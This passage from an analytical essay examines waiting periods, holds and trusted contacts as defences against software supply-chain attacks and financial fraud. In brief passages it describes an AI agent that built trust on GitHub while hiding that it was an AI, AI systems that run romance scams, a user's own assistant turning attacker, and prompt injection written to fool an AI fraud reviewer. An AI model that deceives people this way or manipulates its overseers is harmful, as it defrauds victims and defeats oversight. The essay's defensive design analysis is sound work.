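Woodruff replied that security companies do much of the detecting and have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, according to Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026). These companies can scan a release before ordinary users install it. Woodruff also expects some people to keep installing new releases immediately, whatever everyone else does.

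An attack on axios, a popular package for sending web requests, supports his reply. In March 2026, attackers took over the lead maintainer's account and published two versions that pulled in a second, malicious package. The security company Socket flagged the malicious package about six minutes after it appeared, but the two axios versions stayed online for hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A delay gives people time to act on a warning as well as to discover the attack.

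Attackers could adapt by hiding malware that does nothing until the usual wait has passed. A commenter replying to yossarian, in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, wrote that scanners could run the code on a computer with a false date to trigger it early, and that attackers could respond by checking the real time over the internet.

Some malware already delays part of its attack. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages whose second stage started 48 to 96 hours after installation. But the first stage stole the keys to crypto wallets within seconds, and on servers that build software automatically, the second stage ran immediately. The attackers were probably trying to avoid notice on developers' computers rather than to outlast a dependency cooldown. The delay also didn't stop researchers from finding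 the malware, because they could examine the code already in the package.

Woodruff, who posts as yossarian, pointed out that attackers face a trade-off. A popular package reaches more people than an obscure one but tends to draw attention sooner. A fraudster who sends every victim a different message avoids much of this trade-off, because adding victims doesn't make any one conversation more visible.

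Critics in the same discussion objected that Woodruff's eight-out-of-ten figure came from attacks made before waiting was common. Woodruff agreed that the figure described the past and that defences weaken as attackers respond. The same limitation applies to most of Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases, whose attackers had little reason to plan for a delay.

### When the clock starts

Software attackers also prepare early. According to Trend Micro, the axios attackers published a harmless version of their second package about 18 hours before the malicious one, to avoid alarms about brand-new packages. A delay that restarts with each version would still have applied to the malicious one.

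A delay needs to start when other people can see what they are supposed to check, whether that is a piece of code or the details of a payment, but some delays can start earlier. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot measured the age of GitHub Actions, which are scripts that automate work on a project, from the date of the underlying code rather than the date of release. An attacker could keep a version private for 100 days and then release it, and it would immediately pass a seven-day wait before anyone outside had a chance to examine it.

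Paterson proposes that registries hold every new release for a few days before distributing it and notify the package's maintainers while it waits. A maintainer whose account someone had stolen would then learn of a release she never made. This would remove the need for careless users to install each release first, but it wouldn't stop a malicious maintainer.

### Two years inside XZ Utils

An attacker did become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a package for compressing files that many Linux systems include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan won his trust:

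- **29 October 2021:** Jia Tan sends a first, harmless improvement.
- **April to June 2022:** Other accounts, probably fake, complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control. He replies that he has long-term mental health problems and that the project is an unpaid hobby.
- **30 December 2022:** By this date, Jia Tan can change the project's code directly.
- **18 March 2023:** Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time.
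- **24 February 2024:** Jia Tan publishes a version with a hidden backdoor, which would let the attacker run commands on some Linux computers.
- **29 March 2024:** Andres Freund, a developer, warns the public.

Jia Tan spent almost 28 months gaining trust before releasing the XZ Utils backdoor. Requiring new contributors to wait a year before publishing a release wouldn't have delayed the attacker, whose first release came more than 16 months after their first contribution. The waiting period would have overlapped with work the attacker had to do anyway.

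A seven-day wait before installing the release wouldn't have helped either, because 34 days passed between the release and the public warning. The backdoored package also got through the wait that Debian, a version of Linux, requires before software moves from its "unstable" edition to its "testing" edition.

Slower release schedules probably limited the damage. When Freund found the backdoor, it had reached test versions of two Linux systems, Debian and Fedora. According to a commenter in the discussion with yossarian, Freund was running Debian's testing edition and noticed that logins had become slow. The longer wait for stable editions helped because someone was using the software in the meantime and happened to investigate a small fault.

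Even this patient attacker eventually had to hurry. On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed a change to another part of Linux that would apparently have defeated the backdoor. The change was accepted on 5 March. Over the following weeks, Jia Tan published an updated backdoor, and Jia Tan and other accounts urged Debian and Ubuntu to adopt it. The timeline describes this as a race, and one security researcher speculated that the proposed change had made the attacker speed up.

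Waiting can therefore be costly even when the attacker's time is free, because the opportunity may disappear. If g is the chance per hour of this happening, a patient attacker succeeds with probability

P = e^(−(h + g)D)

A fraud victim might spend her savings on a new roof, or another bank might close the account meant to receive them. Cheap AI labour lowers c, the cost of an hour's work, but not g.

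AI could, however, shorten the time an attacker needs to become trusted. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an AI agent called Kai Gritun that submitted technically correct fixes to software projects without revealing on GitHub that it was an AI. It quickly built a reputation that would have taken a person months. An attacker could use such agents to approach hundreds of projects at once instead of spending two years on one. But if the agents behaved alike, a maintainer who exposed one could help other projects find the rest.

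## What must happen during the delay, and what does it cost users?

A delay is most likely to stop a patient attacker if someone outside the attacker's control learns about the pending change and can act on it. The best evidence comes from FBI agents who contact victims of investment fraud, and from American laws that let financial advisers hold a payment and call someone the client trusts. For most other features, the only evidence is individual cases or their designers' expectations. All of these features require honest users to give up some time, privacy or control over their own money.

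### Telling the victim something new

An alert usually defeats a thief who has stolen a login, because the owner sees a change they didn't request. A caller coaching a victim live can explain the alert away, and the victim of a romance fraudster, human or AI, already knows about the change.

A message with new information can work even on these victims. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents look for people who are sending money to fake crypto investments and tell them it's a scam. In 2025 they notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom hadn't realised they were being scammed, according to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions*. The FBI estimates that this saved them more than $225 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on how much they would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe.

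The FBI agents send an email and then phone, and one told WMAR that he had called people at work. A bank's automatic text is much weaker. A customer can easily ignore "Your new limit applies from 2 p.m.", but might not ignore "other customers have reported the account you are about to pay". A patient attacker can still prepare the victim by telling her in advance that her bank will try to talk her out of the investment. Learning the truth can also be dangerous. The FBI referred 38 of the people it contacted in 2025 for suicide intervention.

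Charlie, an American financial company for people aged 62 and over, pauses a transaction for up to six hours when a customer adds a recipient, uses an unfamiliar device or transfers more than $100 (Nawrocki, 2024, *A New Tool for Fighting Scams*). During the pause, it sends notices by app, text and email, along with advice about scams. The $100 threshold would catch the average British romance scam payment of £640, which many daily limits would let through. Three channels are also harder for a thief to block than one. But all three lead to the account owner, who may soon stop reading the messages if every $150 transfer triggers three of them. The pauses may well help, but Nawrocki gives no figures on fraud before and after they were introduced.

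Google uses a much shorter interruption against scammers who coach victims over the phone. If an Android user opens a participating banking app while sharing the screen on a call with an unknown number, the phone shows a warning and makes the user wait 30 seconds. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* credits the British trial with helping thousands of users end potentially costly calls. The company doesn't report how many ignored the warning. The pause applies only during calls with numbers that aren't in the user's contacts, so it won't affect a romance fraudster whose number the victim saved months ago, or one who only sends messages.

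### Cancelling, confirming and expiring

Cancelling should take one step, because a victim who has just discovered the fraud may be frightened and short of time. In April 2026, India's central bank suggested delaying most transfers of ₹10,000 or more by an hour, during which the payer could cancel for any reason. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) also proposed a "kill switch" that disables all digital payments from an account, as Singaporean banks already offer. Turning payments back on would require stricter identity checks. These tools help the owner of a stolen login or a phone scam victim who has hung up, but not someone who still wants to pay.

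Requiring users to confirm again at the end of the wait protects people who have lost interest, and it forces a phone scammer to reach the victim twice. Android requires a fingerprint, face or PIN after its one-day wait (Forsythe 2026, *Android developer verification*). But a romance fraudster can remind the victim to confirm in the next day's conversation, and an AI system can send a reminder the minute the wait ends.

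The confirmation also has to include the right question. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman describes a customer it calls Cain, who raised his transfer limit and sent the equivalent of A$300,000 to an investment scammer. Several days later, his bank called to confirm the transfer details and then released the money. The details were correct because Cain did want to make the payment. A few days after the call, the scammer offered him a second investment paying 11%, which made him suspicious because it seemed too good to be true. If the bank had asked how he found the first investment, he might have become suspicious before it released the money.

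Automatic expiry protects against whoever comes later, such as a thief who steals the phone after the user has finished with the looser setting. It doesn't stop the person who requested the change, but it makes early requests less useful to a patient attacker. If a raised limit expires after seven days, a romance fraudster who gets his victim to raise her limit three weeks early must get her to keep renewing it, and each renewal triggers another notice. He could ask later instead, but then the delay would begin when he was ready to take the money.

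Renewals would take an AI system very little effort, though each would give the victim another reason to wonder why it cared about the setting. An attacker can also easily defeat expiry if the user can decline it. Android lets users loosen the setting for seven days or indefinitely, and an attacker will recommend the second. Even then, the phone still shows a warning before each installation from an unverified developer, so some protection remains.

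### Someone the attacker has never met

A relative may see through a story that the victim has believed for months. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's article *APP Scams and Fraud* describes a woman who had already paid fraudsters more than £500,000. A phone call from her son ended the fraud. When he asked how she was, she told him she wasn't supposed to say so, but she was helping the financial regulator trap a criminal inside her bank.

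This is an anecdote, and no bank had prompted the son to call. But it shows that a simple call can expose a fraud even when a very large loss has not. To make such calls depend less on luck, the article proposes that banks delay first payments for 24 hours and tell a relative or carer about them, without giving that person access to the account.

Better evidence comes from laws that 30 American states had adopted by 2020. These allow, but do not require, financial professionals, mainly brokers and investment advisers, to contact a client's trusted contact and to hold a suspicious withdrawal for 15 to 25 days. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compared states before and after adoption. Reports of elder financial abuse fell, and so did financial crimes against older people in police data. The police data matter because advisers could have filed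 fewer reports simply by clearing up their suspicions with a phone call.

The effect was modest and took time to develop. In an earlier version of their paper, Carlin and colleagues estimated 0.3 fewer reported cases a month per county by the second year and 0.6 fewer by the fourth. The fourth-year drop equals 15% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the monthly counts vary. *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a Rice Business Wisdom interview with two of the researchers, gives the drop as 15% "relative to the average level of abuse", which would be a different result and may be a mistake.

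The study can't separate the effect of phone calls from that of holds, because the laws introduced both. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that calling a trusted contact settled nine cases out of ten, which suggests that the calls caused much of the fall. Deterrence may also explain some of it. Relatives were suspects in 36% of a sample of abuse cases, and a nephew may decide not to exploit his aunt if he learns that her adviser can phone her daughter. A distant fraudster or an AI system may never learn of the arrangement, or may not be deterred by it.

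The laws had a larger effect in places where older people were more isolated, judging by Facebook connections and the number of religious congregations per head. This is encouraging because isolated people would be the easiest victims for a patient attacker. A delay that depends on a neighbour noticing would presumably work worst in those places. Perhaps an attentive adviser partly replaces the missing neighbour. But these are measures of places, so they don't show that the most isolated individuals benefited.

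### Notice or approval

A trusted contact who only receives a notice must see it before the delay ends and persuade the victim to stop. An attacker can choose when the delay starts, for instance by having the victim begin a 12-hour wait while her trusted contact, her daughter, is on a long flight. If the daughter must approve the payment, the money stays in the account until she does.

India plans to offer customers the second arrangement. Under draft rules from November 2026, the trusted person would have one hour to approve a transfer above a set amount, or the bank would cancel it, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran. The scheme would start in July 2027. It leaves out transfers through UPI, India's instant payment system, which carries 86.7% of payments by number, according to Business Today's *Can a trusted family member stop you from losing your life savings*. A fraudster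 could ask for the money through UPI instead, though perhaps in smaller amounts.

A patient attacker's best strategy is to become the trusted person. A woman who believes she is engaged to a man she met online may sincerely name him as her trusted person. India's April paper proposed a 24-hour wait before any change of trusted person, but the man can easily wait a day. It would be safer to tell the existing trusted person about the change, or to make the wait much longer than the one on ordinary payments.

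A survey for FINRA's education foundation in December 2022 found that only 38% of American investors had authorised a trusted contact, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023). The more recent figure is only slightly higher, at 42%, even though brokers have had to ask customers to name one since 2018.

### Questions from the bank

A bank employee can be the outsider for customers without a contact. A survey by the American Bankers Association's foundation, reposted by NASGA (2025), found that half of the banks in states with hold laws had used those laws, in some cases to call a relative or the police.

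Staff training appears to make a large difference. *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (Virginia Tech, 2019) describes a study by the university and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Employees who had taken AARP's course saved an average of $865, compared with $70 for others. A few very large cases can skew averages like these, and AARP was testing its own course. Still, a twelvefold gap suggests that a hold works much better when the person on the phone knows what to ask.

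A human check can stop a thief who doesn't know the customer's history, and sometimes a caller who hasn't had time to coach the victim. But a patient attacker has time for coaching. British and Dutch victims gave their banks cover stories supplied by fraudsters, and an AI system could presumably tailor one to each customer. Staff can do better by checking facts the victim can't confirm, such as who owns the receiving account. The FCA found that some firms also looked for suspicious combinations of transactions, such as spending on dating sites followed by a loan and a money transfer. In one case, a monitoring system let through three small payments to a new recipient but held the fourth and fifth on the same day for review, which prevented further losses.

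Banks could also check the receiving account. India's April paper proposed capping the money an account could receive at ₹25 lakh (₹2.5 million) a year, unless the bank had evidence that the owner needed more. The bank would hold any excess until the owner proved it was legitimate, and return it after about 30 days if the owner couldn't. This doesn't require changing the victim's mind, so it could work against any of the attackers, including an AI system that never makes a mistake in conversation. The attacker could spread the money over more accounts, but would have to find them. The November draft dropped the proposal.

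### Longer waits for larger sums

Most fraud losses come from large payments, so a bank can protect most of the money without delaying small payments. In India, payments above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported frauds but 98.5% of the money lost, and those above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of losses. A bank could therefore delay payments above ₹10,000 for an hour and those above ₹50,000 for a day.

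Those percentages describe payments made before any threshold existed. Once fraudsters know the threshold, they can split a large sum into payments just below it, so it should apply to the running total. They can also begin by asking for a small payment. In GASA's article, an older woman agreed with her son to try a modest crypto investment. The delay on first payments no longer applied after that, and the fraudster persuaded her to make several large payments over the following weeks. Her son knew about the investment but had approved only the harmless first payment. A second notice when the amount jumped would have been much more informative than the first.

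### Switching off a guardian program

Turning off a guardian program is a harder problem than loosening a transfer limit, because the program is meant to detect the attacker. A man whose program flagged the woman he had been writing to for two months might now want to turn it off. How should his request work?

The simplest option is to keep the guardian fully active for a day after the user asks to turn it off. Google says Android does something similar on a small scale by preventing users from turning off Play Protect, its scanner for malicious apps, during certain phone calls. How much the extra day helps depends on what the guardian can do. If it can hold a payment, a romance scammer can't take the user's money until the day is over. If it can only warn the user, the extra day does little, because the user has already decided to ignore it. In either case, the scammer can be affectionate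 for 24 hours, ask for nothing, and resume the scam once the guardian is off.

A notice to his sister has a better chance of ending the fraud, because the woman has had no opportunity to manipulate her. The sister needs the delay too, since the money may already be gone if she hears only after the guardian is off. "Your brother has asked to turn off his scam protection" might not worry her, though. "He asked an hour after it warned him about someone he met online" probably would, but it also reveals a relationship he may have wanted to keep private. When he sets up the guardian, he could choose how much it would tell her.

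A second AI system could review the request without telling his family anything. It could read the whole correspondence in seconds, at any hour, and ask him why he wants the change. But the attacker might persuade the reviewer too. The woman's messages are part of the evidence, so she can write them with the reviewer in mind. She might include instructions aimed at an AI reader (prompt injection) or just keep the conversation innocent. The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested failed to recognise romance baiting, although a reviewer looking for fraud should do better. The man will also sincerely repeat her arguments. If the guardian and the reviewer run on the same model, whatever fooled the guardian may well fool the reviewer.

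If the reviewer can waive the delay when a request seems genuine, an attacker who persuades it doesn't have to wait at all. Even a persuasive attacker would still have to wait the full day if the reviewer could only lengthen the delay or call in a person.

False alarms are another reason to limit the reviewer's powers. Suppose 1,000 people ask to switch off their guardians in a month, and attackers have deceived ten of them. A reviewer that catches 80% of the deceived and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag eight victims and about 50 honest users. If it could refuse requests, it would force about 50 people to keep software they don't want in order to protect eight. A flag that only added two days and a phone call from a trained person would be much easier to justify. These numbers are invented, but honest requests will almost certainly outnumber deceived ones, so most flags could be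 wrong even if the reviewer is fairly accurate.

The reviewer should also consider evidence other than text the attacker could have written, such as how soon the request followed a warning, whether a large payment is pending, and whether other users turned off their guardians after hearing from the same contact. If the attacker is the user's own AI assistant, it must not be able to press the switch, answer the reviewer, or read the alert before the user does. A fingerprint check at the end of the delay would require the user to take part, though the assistant may have persuaded the user to do so.

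Switching off could also be temporary by default. If the guardian came back on after a week and read the messages it had missed, it could warn him about the request for money. That would protect him only if he hadn't paid yet, and he would have to let it read those messages.

### What honest customers pay

A hold can cost an honest customer money, as a New Zealand case shows. On a Friday in January 2025, a man called Antonio in the case note asked his bank to transfer $500,000 to buy gold. The bank refused because of the size of the payment, the risks of investing in gold, and a scam he had fallen for a week earlier. It didn't clearly explain this until Monday, according to the Banking Ombudsman's *Bank entitled to delay acting on customer's instructions over fraud concerns* (2026). He supplied the evidence the bank wanted, heard nothing by the next day, and paid another way. The exchange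 rate had moved in the meantime, and the gold cost him $5,000 more.

The Ombudsman decided that the bank didn't owe the customer the $5,000, because it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. He accepted $1,500 for the poor service and the interest he had lost. The bank could have kept its fraud check and still avoided part of the harm by telling him on Friday what was wrong and what evidence would settle it. A fraudster would also learn something from that explanation, but a good story is unlikely to be enough if the bank asks for documents it can verify independently.

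His loss was 1% of the payment. Suppose every honest customer in his position lost that much, and that holds saved the whole sum in half of the cases that really were scams. A hold would then be worthwhile on average if

p × 0.5 × $500,000 > (1 − p) × $5,000

where p is the chance that the payment is a scam. This holds when p is above about 2%, or one payment in 50. The true threshold may be lower, because exchange rates also move in customers' favour. But the average hides who bears the cost. The honest customer pays for a protection that, on this occasion, benefits only other people. Antonio's case also shows how a hold can fail: he was able to pay by other means, so if the gold seller had been a fraudster, the money would probably have gone anyway.

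Telling the bank in advance doesn't necessarily help. Another customer called his bank on the day he planned to buy $20,000 of cryptocurrency, but its fraud system still stopped the payment. He claimed that missing the best moment to buy cost him $9,000, according to the Banking Ombudsman's *Customer's instruction did not release bank from obligation to check crypto-currency payment* (2025). The call gave the bank little assurance, because a coached victim could have made it too.

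Exemptions for urgent payments have the same problem. India's April paper proposed letting customers exempt a particular payment or recipient from the one-hour delay, but it conceded that fraudsters might persuade them to do so. GASA's article argues that real emergencies are rare. It draws on years of asking people when they last needed to send over £500 to someone new whose account details they didn't have a day earlier. The only convincing example was a person buying a £10,000 car from a private seller. This informal survey wouldn't have included many people facing a medical bill or fleeing a violent home.

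Carlin and Umar told Rice Business Wisdom that customer complaints didn't rise in the states that adopted the hold laws, which is some evidence that the holds didn't burden customers much. But those laws concern suspicious withdrawals by older clients, and a delay on everyone's payments would inconvenience far more people.

### When the trusted person is the danger

Trusted contacts protect people better from strangers than from their own families, because the person a customer is most likely to name may also be the one most able to steal from her. In the American sample of abuse cases, 36% involved relatives and 25% involved caregivers, with some overlap. Losses averaged $50,200 when the victim knew the perpetrator and $17,000 when the perpetrator was a stranger.

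Susan Edmunds, a New Zealand journalist, reported on an 84-year-old woman with limited English who asked her bank to add her son to her accounts so he could help. The bank made him a joint owner. When she later tried to move money from her term deposit into her own account, he objected and the bank froze the money. The Ombudsman found no evidence that staff had spoken to her alone, and recommended $10,000 in compensation. She might still have to go to court to get her money. A joint owner has more power than a trusted contact normally would, but the case shows what could go wrong if a contact can block payments indefinitely.

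A notice alone can also be dangerous. If a woman is secretly saving to leave a violent husband, an alert to him that she has raised her transfer limit could put her life at risk. She would need to replace him as her contact without his finding out. But telling the old contact about any change is a good defence against a fraudster who wants to take the role himself, so a single rule can't protect both her and a fraudster's target.

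Banks could reduce this conflict by offering customers without a safe relative a professional contact, such as a lawyer or a trained employee. They could also ask each customer in private, away from the person who brought her to the branch. The American laws allow for judgment, since advisers don't have to call a trusted contact they suspect. An automatic system lacks that discretion unless someone builds it in.

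### Chosen and imposed delays

Delays that people choose for themselves are easy to defend. If someone sets a three-day wait on her savings and it later annoys her, the wait is still enforcing her own decision. SwissBorg's withdrawal delay works this way, as does GASA's proposal to let customers choose an amount above which every payment would wait a day.

The drawback is that few people may choose a delay. Loewenstein's work suggests that calm people underestimate how much pressure will change their behaviour. Few customers have named a trusted contact, which suggests that many never get round to setting up this kind of protection. A patient attacker would presumably target customers who have no delay.

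Supporters of compulsory delays argue that deception has already taken away the victim's choice. The woman moving €20,000 to a "safe account" wants to keep her savings, and a delay helps her do that. The argument is strong in her case, but the same delay applies to thousands of customers whom nobody has deceived. For them, the justification has to be that the inconvenience is small and that they may one day be in her position.

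The argument weakens as the restriction grows, because a compulsory trusted person can overrule a decision that a one-hour wait would only postpone. India's April paper would have required people aged 70 and over, and people with disabilities, to get a trusted person's approval for most transfers above ₹50,000. A competent 71-year-old would have needed permission to lend her daughter more than that. The paper noted that the trusted person would influence how the owner could use the account despite having no legal interest in it. These customers could have opted out 24 hours after asking, which makes the requirement closer to a strong default than a ban.

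After public feedback, the central bank largely moved from requiring protections to letting customers choose them. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) reports that the November draft dropped the one-hour delay and kept customer-set limits and a stop switch. The trusted person became optional for everyone. This respects customers who know what they want, but leaves those who never sign up unprotected, probably including some of the people of most concern in the April paper.

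A default with a delayed opt-out falls between the two. GASA's article proposes delaying everyone's first payments by 24 hours and letting customers opt out with 72 hours' notice. An honest customer who dislikes the delay would have to wait three days only once. A fraudster on the phone would have to keep the victim convinced for three days. A patient attacker could do that and then face no delay, so the notice period helps against him only if someone else is notified of the request. But a customer who opts out for privacy may object more to the notification than to the delay.
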